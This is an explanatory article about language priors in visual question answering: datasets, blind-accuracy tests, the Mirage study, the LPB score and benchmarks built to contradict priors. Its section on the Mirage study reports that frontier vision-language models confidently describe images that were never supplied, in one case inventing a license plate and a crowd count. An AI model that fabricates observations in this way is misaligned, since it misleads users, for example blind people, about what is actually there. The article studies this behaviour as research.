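# Language priors in visual question answering and their removal by causal-effect subtraction

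## The task, and why guessing from the question pays

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of giving a short answer to a text question about an image, such as how many dogs a photograph shows. One use is to help people with impaired sight find out what is around them. Many such questions have a likely answer before anyone has seen the image. The *language prior* is the distribution of answers that a model predicts from the question's wording alone, and a system that relies on it can score well while making little use of the image. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual VQA*, proposed treating this reliance as a causal effect of the question on the answer, estimating that effect separately, and subtracting it from the system's answer scores. Whether such corrections improve the use of the image or merely shift the answers is contested.

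*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) set out the task for free-form questions and released the dataset now called VQA v1. Its main part has 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes. Online workers wrote three questions about each photograph, and ten other workers answered every question. A system's answer earns one mark if at least three of the ten workers gave the same answer, two-thirds of a mark if two did, and a third if one did. Almost nine in ten of the human answers are a single word.

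### Two kinds of system

Because the answers are so short and repetitive, a VQA system can choose from a fixed list instead of generating text. The older design, a classifier, works this way. Agrawal and colleagues used the 1,000 most frequent answers, which cover 82.67% of the answers in their training and validation data. One network turned the photograph into a vector (an ordered list of numbers), another did the same for the question, and the model multiplied the two vectors element by element. Further layers converted the product into 1,000 scores, one per answer. The model cannot give an answer that is missing from the list, whatever the photograph shows. Niu and colleagues built their subtraction for classifiers of this type.

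Today's systems are mostly vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design with three modules. A vision encoder converts the image into a grid of features. A small network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of features into one vector of the size that the language model expects. The language model then processes these vectors together with the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in the preceding generation, Qwen2.5-VL, the image vectors enter the language model's context like the vectors of any other token (a word or a piece of one). To generate text, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, emits one, appends it to the text and repeats. It isn't limited to a fixed list of answers, so it can reply "yellow", "green" or "The bananas look unripe".

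### From scores to a training loss

Both designs end in the same arithmetic. Take a photograph of green bananas and the question "What color are the bananas?", an example from Niu and colleagues that will recur throughout. Suppose for simplicity that only three answers are available. The model gives each a *logit*, the raw score before scores become probabilities. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to one:

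p(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

where z_a is the logit of answer a and the sum runs over all the answers. *Cross-entropy*, the usual training loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. It is zero for complete confidence in the right answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

| Answer | Logit | Probability | Loss if this answer is correct |
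|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.0 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| green | 1.0 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| brown | 0.0 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

This model would answer "yellow", but the bananas are green, so its loss is 1.408. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all examples. The error signal on each logit is the probability the model gave that answer, minus 1 if the answer is correct. Here training pushes the logit of "green" up with a strength of 0.755 and the logit of "yellow" down with a strength of 0.665. If the bananas had been yellow, the upward push on "yellow" would have been only 0.335. A vision-language model learns from the same loss, applied to each token of the reference text.

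### How lopsided the answers are

In VQA v1, "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "white" to 23% of those that begin "What color are the" (Zhang, Goyal and colleagues, 2015, *Yin and Yang*). *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) adds that "2" is correct for 39% of "How many" questions, and that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a", without reading the rest of it, scores 87%. Later papers usually round the tennis and "Do you see a" figures to 40% and 90%.

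These two regularities have different causes. "Tennis" is presumably a frequent answer because tennis is common in the photographs. "Yes" is frequent because the workers could see the image when they wrote their questions. People seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture that has none, so "yes" is right for 98% of the questions that begin "Is there a clock". Zhang and colleagues had pointed out this effect, called visual priming bias. It matters for practical use because a blind person who asks whether there is a clock in the room has not seen the room, so the 90% would probably not carry over to such questions.

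Agrawal and colleagues tried to prevent questions that could be answered without the picture by telling workers to stump an imaginary smart robot with questions that required the image. But the instruction applied to one question at a time. Each question about a clock does require the image, in the sense that its wording does not settle the answer. The regularity appears only across thousands of questions, which no single worker could see.

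Balancing the answers over the dataset as a whole would not be enough either, a point Goyal and colleagues made when they designed VQA v2, a rebalanced successor. A dataset could contain equal numbers of "yes" and "no" and still have "yes" after nearly every "Is there a clock" and "no" after most questions that begin "Is the man standing". Guessing from the question relies on the distribution of answers given the question, P(A|Q), which a model can learn from text alone.

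### Why training finds the shortcut

Suppose that 90% of the "Do you see a" questions in the training data have the answer "yes" and the rest "no". A network that has learned nothing gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and its average cross-entropy is ln 2, or 0.693. Now let it predict "yes" with probability 0.9 every time, whatever the photograph. Its loss is 0.105 on the "yes" cases and 2.303 on the "no" cases, and the average is

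0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.325

The network has cut its loss by more than half without using the image. This change is easy to learn, because the network can produce these probabilities just by associating the opening words of the question with a constant gap of 2.197 between the logits of "yes" and "no". To do better, it must recognise clocks, dogs, umbrellas and whatever else people ask about.

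The error signal shrinks at the same time, falling from 0.5 to 0.1 on each "yes" case. It rises to 0.9 on each "no" case, but those cases are only a tenth of the data, so nine small upward pushes cancel each large downward one. The network can then reduce the loss no further using the question's opening words alone. About 71% of the remaining loss comes from the "no" cases, and the network can reduce it only by finding something in those photographs that distinguishes them from the "yes" cases.

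Training may still go beyond the shortcut. The remaining 0.325 rewards any use of the image, and the early classifiers outscored versions of themselves that received only the question. The arithmetic shows what a network gains first and most easily. How much more it learns depends largely on how many counterexamples the data contain, and for bananas there are few. Goyal and colleagues gave workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one that changed the answer to a question. The workers reported that this was impossible for 22% of the questions. "What color is the banana?" was a typical failure, because hardly any picture showed a banana that was not yellow. In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) argue that linking the words "what", "color" and "bananas" to "yellow" is much easier for a model than detecting a banana and assessing its color.

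Ordinary testing does not reveal that a model is guessing from the question. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test sets. The test is therefore in-domain, meaning that its answer frequencies match those of the training data, so a prior that lowered the training loss also raises the test score. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, describe models that default to "2" for "how many", "white" for "what color is" and "yes" for "is the", and still reach acceptable scores on such tests.

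### The useful part and the harmful part

A model should keep some of what it infers from the question. In the same 2017 paper, Agrawal and colleagues distinguish between using the question to decide what to recognise in the image and using it to decide which answers are plausible. A system asked "What color are the bananas?" can infer that it should look at the bananas and answer with a color. Niu and colleagues similarly distinguish "good" language context, which narrows the answers to colors, from "bad" language bias, which ties bananas to yellow.

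With 1,000 possible answers, an even guess gives a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.91. If the words "what color" restrict the guess to the eleven basic color terms of English, the loss falls to ln 11, or 2.40, and the correct answer is almost always one of those eleven. If the model instead puts a probability of 0.8 on "yellow" and spreads the rest evenly over the other ten colors, the loss drops to 0.22 for a photograph of yellow bananas. For a photograph of green bananas it rises to 3.91, which is worse than an even guess among the eleven colors.

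Whether a prior is harmful therefore depends on the photograph. In a dark or blurred picture, "yellow" is a sensible guess, and a system without any such expectation would do worse. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, studied this trade-off in eleven open vision-language models, using images that contradict what a model expects. They measured the prior by withholding the image and taking the logit of the expected answer minus the logit of the answer that the image supports. The models favored the image's answer over the expected one more often when the picture was clearer and when the prior was weaker, and both effects were statistically distinguishable from zero in ten of the eleven models. Together, however, the effects accounted for only 3 to 10% of the variation in held-out cases, so the strength of the prior is a poor guide to any single answer.

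### Where the prior comes from

A classifier's prior is easy to trace because the network learns its answers from the VQA training set and tends to favor those that are common there. Anyone with the data can count the answers to questions that begin "What sport is" and see roughly which ones the model will favor.

A vision-language model usually starts from a language model already trained on a large body of text. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the common recipe as aligning a vision encoder with such a model, then training all the parts together. Qwen3-VL follows this order. Its first stage updates only the merger, on about 67 billion tokens, and joint training follows on about a trillion. By the time joint training begins, the language model has had many chances to learn which words usually follow "bananas are".

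Text is an uneven record of the world because people tend to leave the obvious unsaid. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitised books. They also found that the colors language models of the time gave to common objects were closer to the frequencies in text than to people's judgements. A prior from pretraining may therefore differ from both the answer counts in a VQA dataset and the colors of real bananas, so one has to measure it for each model.

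The order of training seems to matter too. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta, varied how much pure text a model processed before its first images, from none to 800 billion tokens. A longer text-only phase led to less attention on the image and lower scores on most visual tasks. The researchers call this pattern "vision laziness" and link it to greater reliance on language priors, though that link is an interpretation of activity inside the network. In separate runs that trained models on text and images together from the start, adding text to a fixed amount of visual data improved visual understanding, so text can supply useful knowledge as well as the shortcut.

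The green bananas are a fairly easy case for current models. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recolored everyday objects and asked three vision-language models "What color is this?" All three answered more than 80% correctly, only slightly below their results on the normal colors. Counting is harder. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to show unusual counts, such as a rabbit with four ears. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. In 77% of the errors on edited pictures, the model gave the usual count for that animal or object.

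Experiments by Alzahrani and colleagues also complicate the definition of a language prior. When they replaced the subject's name in the question with a general word, such as "parrot" with "animal", the results hardly changed. The expectation must have come mainly from recognising the parrot in the picture rather than from the wording of the question. Similarly, a model asked "What color are these?" could favor "yellow" if it recognised bananas in the photograph, even though the question doesn't mention them.

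## Testing with the image taken away

*Blind accuracy*, a model's accuracy when it receives the question but not the image, is the most direct measure of how much a question gives away about its answer. Researchers have reported it since the early VQA datasets. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal and colleagues give two blind baselines. The first, which needs no neural network, groups questions by their opening words and always gives the most common training answer for the group, such as "tennis" for "What sport". It scored 35.13% on VQA v1 and 32.06% on the rebalanced VQA v2. The second, a network trained on questions and answers alone, scored 48.23% and 43.01%. It could read the whole question, and "What color are the bananas?" narrows the answer further than "What color are the".

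Giving a similar network the image as well helped less than one might expect:

| Question type | v1, question only | v1, with image | v2, question only | v2, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 79.05 | 79.82 | 67.95 | 73.06 |
| Number | 33.70 | 33.87 | 30.97 | 34.41 |
| Other | 28.81 | 40.54 | 27.20 | 39.85 |
| All | 48.23 | 54.40 | 43.01 | 51.61 |

On VQA v1, adding the image raised accuracy by less than one point on yes/no and number questions. The strongest model in the comparison, the winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, scored 60.97% on v1, and a network given no images reached 79% of that score.

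When a network is trained without images, its score is a lower limit on how much the wording of the dataset's questions reveals about the answers. The usual test today takes a model trained with images and withholds them only when it answers. That score also depends on the model, so a low one may mean that the questions reveal little, that the model declined to answer, or that it never learned the dataset's regularities.

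### Running the test on a current model

The tester runs a benchmark normally, then repeats it with the same questions, answer options, prompt and scoring but without the images. The tester has to choose what to send in place of the image and what to tell the model, and both choices can change the result.

Omitting the image is the cleanest option, but some models cannot run without one. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang et al., 2026) sent text alone to the twelve models that accept it and a uniform gray picture to the other eight. However, a gray picture is still visual input, and the correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" is then "no". *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang et al., 2026) compared several ways of removing the image from 100 yes/no questions about objects. It measured how far the model's answer probabilities under each method were from those of a text-only run,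 using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Blocking the model's attention to the image tokens gave a divergence of 0.37, while a black picture gave 2.72, a blurred copy 3.14 and a gray picture 3.27.

A mismatched photograph, taken from another question, keeps the input looking normal, but its content can change the model's answer. A model that reads the photograph carefully may answer "no" to "Is there a clock?" and be marked wrong, when a blind guess of "yes" would have been marked right. The score therefore doesn't measure the language prior alone. It can fall below blind accuracy, and the size of the fall gives some indication of how strongly the model responds to images.

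The tester must also decide whether to mention that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, a Stanford University study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One used the benchmark's ordinary prompt, which still referred to an image. The other added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the guessing prompt on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, the ordinary prompt did better in 23 categories and the guessing prompt in five, and they tied in two.

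Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that a model exploits hidden patterns in a benchmark when it answers as if it had an image, but not when it is told to guess. Their comparison covers only one model, and the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differ in more than one way. Benchmark builders often ask a model to guess so that they can find and discard questions that need no image. Whatever the mechanism, this filter probably misses some of those questions.

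Researchers can remove the image without notice because models seldom report that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about nonexistent images and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. Google's Gemini-3-Pro, for instance, gave a complete Texas license plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate for most models rose to between 90 and 100%.

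Smaller details of the prompt also affect blind accuracy. The multiple-choice prompts in the Mirage study required an answer, which discourages refusals that would lower the score. They also named the benchmark, which in a separate comparison raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on both benchmarks tested, perhaps because its training data included similar questions.

### How much accuracy survives

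The main experiment in the Mirage study used the silent prompt to test four models then at the frontier (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, and Gemini Pro versions 2.5 and 3) on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological and three were general, two of which use video. For each model and benchmark, the mirage score was the accuracy without the image divided by the accuracy with it. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the image. Scores on individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

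Asadi and colleagues add that in every pair, blind accuracy exceeded the gain from supplying images, but their later counts do not fully support this. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32.1%) correctly without images. With images it scored 68.8%, a gain of 36.7 points, which is larger than its blind accuracy. Its mirage score on this benchmark was only 47%.

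The researchers trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, but left out the X-rays. On a held-out private test, the model beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Earlier exposure to the test is unlikely because Alibaba had released the base model about nine months before ReXVQA appeared.

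The small model had been trained on 100,000 examples of how the benchmark's questions and wrong options were written, so the comparison was not a fair test of radiology skill. It does show that those patterns are enough to earn a top score. The small model's score is the modern counterpart of the 48.23% that the question-only network reached on VQA v1, and it is evidence about ReXVQA rather than about how any frontier model interprets an X-ray.

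### Correcting for chance

Dividing one accuracy by the other makes the blind model look more capable than it is, because some blind answers are right by luck. Suppose each question has four options, and a model scores 80% with the image and 56% without it. The raw ratio is 56/80, or 70%. But picking options at random would score 25%, so it is better to compare how far each score rises above that level:

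(blind − chance) / (sighted − chance) = (56 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 31/55 = 56%

The correction for chance matters most when there are few options. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions without the image and scores 80% with it has a raw ratio of 62.5%, although it got no information from the questions. One of the medical benchmarks in the Mirage study, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions. On the four-option MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored 47.9% without the images and 76.0% with them, which gives a raw ratio of 63% and a corrected ratio of 45%.

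Random guessing is a sensible baseline only when the correct answers are spread evenly. If "yes" is right 70% of the time, always answering "yes" scores 70%, so always giving the most common answer is a more informative baseline. Comparing a blind model with both baselines distinguishes accuracy due to luck, to a preference for common answers, and to subtler clues in the question's wording.

HumanVQA shows how much correcting for chance can change a model's apparent dependence on the text. Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two options, the correct answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, so chance is 50%. Twenty models scored 57 to 94% with the images and 49 to 60% without them. GPT-6-Luna, one of OpenAI's 2026 models, fell from 88.4% to 54.3%. Without the images, it kept 61% of its raw accuracy but only 11% of its accuracy above chance.

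The gap between the two studies probably comes mostly from the questions. Many HumanVQA items depend on small details, spatial relations or subtle differences between captions, and their wording seldom favors one option. Some medical questions include a description of the case, which can suggest a diagnosis by itself. Asadi and colleagues also let the models reason at length, which may have helped them extract more from the text, whereas Kang and colleagues asked most of their models for a single letter.

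Open-ended questions make lucky guesses rare. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) collected 540 images from 21 public benchmarks and had Gemini-2.5-Pro write four new questions about each. Three were based on the original question or on simpler sub-questions, and the fourth on the image alone. A language model judged the free-text answers. Without the image, six open models answered only 1 to 9% correctly. The original questions were no easier to guess. The models answered 5 to 9% of them correctly without the image and 40 to 69% with it. The researchers did not test the proprietary models without the image, partly because of cost.

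Singla and colleagues kept the image and varied the question, hoping to isolate reliance on phrasing. All eleven models they tested did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, fell from 69.3% on the original questions to 42.0%. Its accuracy without the image fell much less, from 8.7% to 3.9%, so fewer correct guesses can explain only about 5 of the 27 points. The new questions were mostly just harder, which fits the higher difficulty ratings another language model gave them.

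### What a high blind score shows

A high blind score shows that a benchmark is guessable, but not that the model ignores the images it receives, because a model can guess well without a picture and still rely on one when it has it. Asadi and colleagues write that they do not claim models never use images. GPT-5.1 scores 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with the images than without them, which would be hard to explain if it ignored them.

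Comparing blind and sighted accuracy doesn't show how much a model relies on language priors either. Suppose two models answer 100 questions about the colors of objects, and the object has its expected color in 70 of the photographs. Both models know the expected colors equally well, so both score 70% blind. With the photographs, one model uses the image every time and gets 85% of the colors right. The other gives the expected color unless it notices an exception, which it does for half of the 30, so it also scores 85%.

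| Model | Correct on 70 expected colors | Correct on 30 unexpected colors | Sighted accuracy | Blind accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every photograph | 59.5 | 25.5 | 85% | 70% |
| Defaults to the expected color | 70 | 15 | 85% | 70% |

The overall scores are identical, and so is any ratio computed from them, with or without a correction for chance. The difference shows only in accuracy on the unexpected colors, where one model gets 85% correct and the other 50%. This is why tests such as VQA-CP change the usual answers between training and test.

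Low blind accuracy can mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a strong prior. If a benchmark contains only green bananas, a model that always answers "yellow" when asked about their color scores zero without the image, because its prior is wrong for every question.

### Keeping the questions that models miss when blind

Asadi and colleagues propose one remedy, a procedure called B-Clean that discards the questions models can answer without the image. The tester first runs all the models without images and removes any question that at least one of them answers correctly. The tester then compares the models, with images, on the remaining questions. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the discarded questions, then removes the questions that this model answers correctly as well.

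They applied the basic version to three models and three benchmarks. It left 428 of 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA. Accuracy with images changed as follows:

| Model | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA-MM | MicroVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 61.5 → 15.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0 → 68.2 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 63.5 → 22.1 |
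| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 68.8 → 23.2 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on the first two benchmarks, so guessable questions can affect which model appears better.

The large number of deletions is weaker evidence. If three models guessed independently at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, of them. B-Clean deleted 75% of MMMU-Pro, but it would delete 58% of a four-option benchmark through such guessing even if the text held no clues to the answers.

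Scores can also fall below chance after cleaning. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, where random choice among five options would give 20%. This can happen because the procedure keeps only questions that the models answered wrongly without the image. A model that cannot make out the image and repeats its blind guess will always be wrong on these questions, whereas on an ordinary benchmark it would sometimes be right. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend B-Clean for comparing the models used in the cleaning, and advise against treating its scores as absolute measures of vision.

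Kang and colleagues had a different use for questions answered wrongly without the image. They built HumanVQA mainly to show how much people's scores depend on viewing conditions, so participants saw each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked. They also used the data to compare models' errors with people's. Models that combine image and question in a language model tended to miss the same questions as people with unlimited viewing time, while the errors of models that encode image and text separately were closer to those of people who saw the image only briefly.

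Answer priors might have produced this pattern, since a language model could share people's expectations without using the image. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the items each model had answered wrongly without the image, between 317 and 498 per model. The prior could not have supplied the right answer on these items. The pattern was slightly weaker but still held. All eleven of the stronger language-model-based systems still matched people who took their time, and all six separate encoders still matched people who saw the image only briefly. When the models ran without the image, their errors did not resemble those from any particular viewing condition. These results are better evidence that the models use the image than blind accuracy alone, but they describe sets of errors and do not show what decided any one answer.

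### Scoring a single answer

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues introduced the LPB ("language prior bias") score, which applies the same comparison to individual answers. It identifies which parts of the input shift the model towards the answer it would give from text alone, and it can be calculated without the correct answer.

The method treats each question token and each small block of the image as a player in a cooperative game. For any subset S of these players, the researchers hide the rest and record the model's probabilities for the answer options, p_S. They also record the probabilities from a text-only run, p_LM, and those with every player hidden, p_∅. The value of the subset is

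v(S) = KL(p_LM ‖ p_∅) − KL(p_LM ‖ p_S)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)], summed over the answer options. A positive value means that the subset moves the model closer to its text-only answer, and a negative value means that it moves the model away. Each player's share is its Shapley value, the average change in v when that player joins, taken over every order in which the players could join.

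The researchers then average the Shapley values of the question tokens, φ_T, and those of the image blocks, φ_V, and combine them:

LPB = φ_T − [ln(1 + exp(−φ_V)) − ln 2]

The bracketed term is zero when the image has no effect. It grows as the image moves the answer away from the prior, and a larger term lowers the score. When the image agrees with the prior, the term becomes slightly negative but never falls below −0.693, so agreement has little effect on the score.

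Suppose "yellow" and "green" are the only options in the green bananas example, and the question and the image are one player each. The model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.5 with both hidden, 0.9 with only the question, and 0.4 with only the image. The table compares two possible outcomes when the model has both.

| Quantity | Model answers "green" | Model answers "yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yellow" with both | 0.2 | 0.8 |
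| v(question) | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| v(image) | −0.183 | −0.183 |
| v(both) | −0.778 | 0.331 |
| Shapley value of the question | −0.114 | 0.441 |
| Shapley value of the image | −0.664 | −0.110 |
| LPB | −0.50 | 0.38 |

With two players, the question's Shapley value is the average of its effect when it comes first, 0.368, and its effect when it joins the image. In the "green" case the second effect is −0.778 − (−0.183), or −0.595, so the average is slightly negative, which a simple blind test would not reveal. Given the question alone, the model favors yellow, but when it also has the image, it uses the question to determine what to look at.

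Real inputs have dozens of players, so there are far too many subsets to try. A standard approximation with 1,500 subsets took about 23 seconds per answer. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a small network that predicts the Shapley values in 0.13 seconds, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.99 with the slower method's values.

In VLind-Bench-LP, a model sees an image that defies common sense and judges whether a statement about it is true. Among 7,578 answers pooled from nine models on this benchmark, accuracy fell from 96% in the tenth with the lowest LPB to 15% in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher LPB than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time.

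Much of this follows from the benchmark's design. The text-only answer is usually wrong there and each question has only two possible answers, so staying close to the prior is almost the same as answering wrongly. On two more ordinary sets of yes/no questions, the corresponding figures for Qwen3-VL-8B were 63.1% and 64.0%, not far above the 50% expected from a useless score. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues acknowledge that a high LPB is appropriate when a question calls for general knowledge, such as which color people associate with stop signs. They also shrank most images to at most 160 pixels on the longer side. Since Vankadaru and DuTell found that models follow the image more often when it is clear, the scores may overstate reliance on the prior at normal resolution.

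LPB can also serve as a training target. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on 6,000 yes/no questions from VQA v2, adding LPB to the usual loss, and compared them with models fine-tuned in the same way without it. Accuracy on VLind-Bench-LP rose by 4.5 points on average, with gains for seven of the eight. Fine-tuning without LPB had added 1.4 points. But the prior is usually wrong on this benchmark, so a model can gain by contradicting its prior more often, and the result does not establish that the models became better at reading images.

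The prompt experiment did not change the model's weights. For each of 374 questions that Qwen3-VL-8B had answered incorrectly, a search tried different opening instructions and kept the one with the lowest LPB. Another language model proposed the instructions, seeing only earlier attempts and their scores. The search corrected 113 answers (30.2%), compared with seven for a neutral opening line. The successful instructions were mostly short reminders to answer from the image. Some corrections changed "true" to "false" and others did the reverse, so the instructions did not merely favor one word. But every question had only two possible answers and the model had started with the wrong one, so any change of answer counted as a correction. A fair estimate of the benefit would also count the correct answers that the same search turns into errors.

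## Testing with answers that contradict the prior

Testing whether a model relies on the image or on its language prior requires questions for which the two lead to different answers. Researchers have obtained such questions by pairing one question with two photographs, by changing which answers are most common between training and test, and by using pictures that contradict common knowledge.

### Two photographs for one question

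Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 by having workers pair each photograph in VQA v1 with a similar one that changed the answer to the question. Workers chose from the photographs whose vectors, computed by an image-recognition network, were closest to the original's. The new photograph had to fit whatever the question assumed, so "What is the woman doing?" required a photograph with a woman in it. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph, and their most common answer became the correct one.

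A model that receives only the question has to give the same answer for both photographs, so, partial marks aside, it can be right about only one. On a set made up entirely of such pairs, it could not score more than 50%, however well it knew the usual answers. But many questions in VQA v2, such as the one about the banana's color, have no partner photograph. For about 9% of the questions, the new majority answer was also the same as the old one. Even so, the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread within a type of question, rose by 56% on average.

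Goyal and colleagues trained several models on the old, unbalanced data and tested them on both the unbalanced and balanced versions. The accuracy of MCB (Multimodal Compact Bilinear pooling), the 2016 challenge winner, fell from 60.36% on the unbalanced test data to 54.22% on the balanced data, and that of a question-only network fell from 48.21% to 41.40%. Because the two losses are similar (6.1 and 6.8 points), MCB probably lost mostly the help it had been getting from the question's wording. Training on the balanced data raised MCB to 59.14%, but that training set was about twice as large. With a balanced set of the original size, MCB reached 56.08%, so more of the recovery came from the extra data (3.1 points) than from the balancing (1.9 points).

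Ordinary VQA scoring grades the answers for the two photographs separately, so a model that always gives the usual answer can still earn half the marks on a pair. The model would score zero if it got credit only when both answers were right.

The newer benchmark NaturalBench also uses pairs, giving each yes/no question one photograph for which the answer is "yes" and one for which it is "no". Vankadaru and DuTell tested three open models from the LLaVA family on it and found that accuracy was 22 to 37 points lower on photographs that contradicted the model's text-only answer than on those that agreed with it. However, that text-only answer mostly reflected a general tendency to say "yes" or "no" and had little to do with the object in question. Pairs expose any default answer, including defaults that don't come from knowledge of the world.

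### Changing the usual answers between training and test

Pairs weaken the prior, but the answers that remain common in training are also common in the test, so a model can still benefit from guessing them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal and colleagues removed that advantage by changing how the existing data is split between training and test. They made versions of the new dataset, VQA-CP (for "changing priors"), from both VQA v1 and v2.

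They first merged the training and validation questions, because the answers to the official test questions are not public. They then grouped the questions by type (the opening words) and correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if both answers are "white", but to different groups if the dog is black. They assigned each whole group to either training or test, so no combination of question type and answer occurs in both.

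Assigning groups at random could fill the test set with words that never appear in the training set. The algorithm therefore goes through the groups one at a time and puts each into the test set unless it is already in the training set. At every step, it lists the words in the test groups' question types and answers that the training set does not yet cover, then adds the unassigned group that covers the most of these words to the training set. When the test set holds about a third of the data, the remaining groups go into the training set.

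Suppose the group with the opening "What color are the" and the answer "green" goes into the test set. The training set must then contain the words "color" and "green", and the group with the opening "What color is the" and the answer "green" supplies both. The model can learn what green looks like from that group, but it never sees "green" as the answer to a question that begins "What color are the". If the group with that opening and the answer "yellow" goes into the training set, the model learns to answer "yellow" to such questions, which is wrong for the green bananas in the test set.

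The procedure keeps most of the vocabulary the same in training and test. In v2, 99.01% of the distinct content words in the test questions also occur in training, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover 95.72% of the test answers. The procedure is not meant to change the photographs either. Training uses about 121,000 of them and the test about 98,000. Together these exceed the 204,721 in the whole dataset, so many photographs must appear in both training and test, with different questions.

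Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested existing models on the ordinary v2 split and again on the new one:

| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for the question type | 32.06 | 8.76 | 23.30 |
| Question-only network | 43.01 | 15.95 | 27.06 |
| Similar network with the image | 51.61 | 19.73 | 31.88 |
| SAN (attends to relevant parts of the image) | 52.02 | 24.96 | 27.06 |
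| NMN (assembles modules to fit the question) | 51.62 | 27.47 | 24.15 |
| MCB | 59.71 | 36.33 | 23.38 |

The simplest baseline should score zero, since its answer is always wrong for the type of question, but it scores 8.76% because the workers sometimes disagreed about the correct answer. SAN was slightly more accurate than NMN on the ordinary split but less accurate on VQA-CP, so the ranking on the ordinary split did not predict which model would perform better when the answers changed.

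MCB's accuracy fell by 11 points on "other" questions, which include colors and objects, by 26 on number questions and by 37 on yes/no questions. It scored 41.01% on yes/no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Poor vision alone would leave a model near 50%, so MCB's training must have biased it towards the wrong answer.

The drop is still not a pure measure of how much a model ignores the image. If "green" was never the correct answer after a certain question opening in training, a classifier may be less likely to choose it there even when it detects the color. A method can also score higher just by avoiding the common training answers, which is a problem when researchers use VQA-CP to judge corrections. The re-split also controls only the prior that a model learns from this dataset. A vision-language model also has priors from its pretraining data, which testers cannot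 rearrange, so they change the images instead.

### Pictures that contradict common knowledge

In *VLind-Bench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to produce scenes such as the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. A wrong answer about such a picture could have several causes, so they put three preliminary tests before the language-prior test. In each test, the model must recognise one statement as true and another as false.

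| Test | What the model receives | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense knowledge | Ordinary picture | She holds a torch | She holds a sword |
| Visual perception | Picture with the sword | The Statue of Liberty is there | An umbrella is there |
| Commonsense bias | Picture with the sword and a text describing it | She holds a sword | She holds a torch |
| Language prior | Picture with the sword only | She holds a sword | She holds a torch |

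The commonsense-bias test identifies models that give the commonsense answer even when a text contradicts it. A model that passes the preliminary tests but fails the last one can state the usual fact, recognise the statue, and answer with the unusual fact when a text states it, but does not give that answer when the picture shows it. However, the perception test asks about the statue and not the sword, so a model could pass it without being able to make out what the statue is holding.

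In 2024 Lee and colleagues found that every model they tested except OpenAI's GPT-4o relied heavily on the prior. The benchmark has since become fairly easy. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 90.0% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

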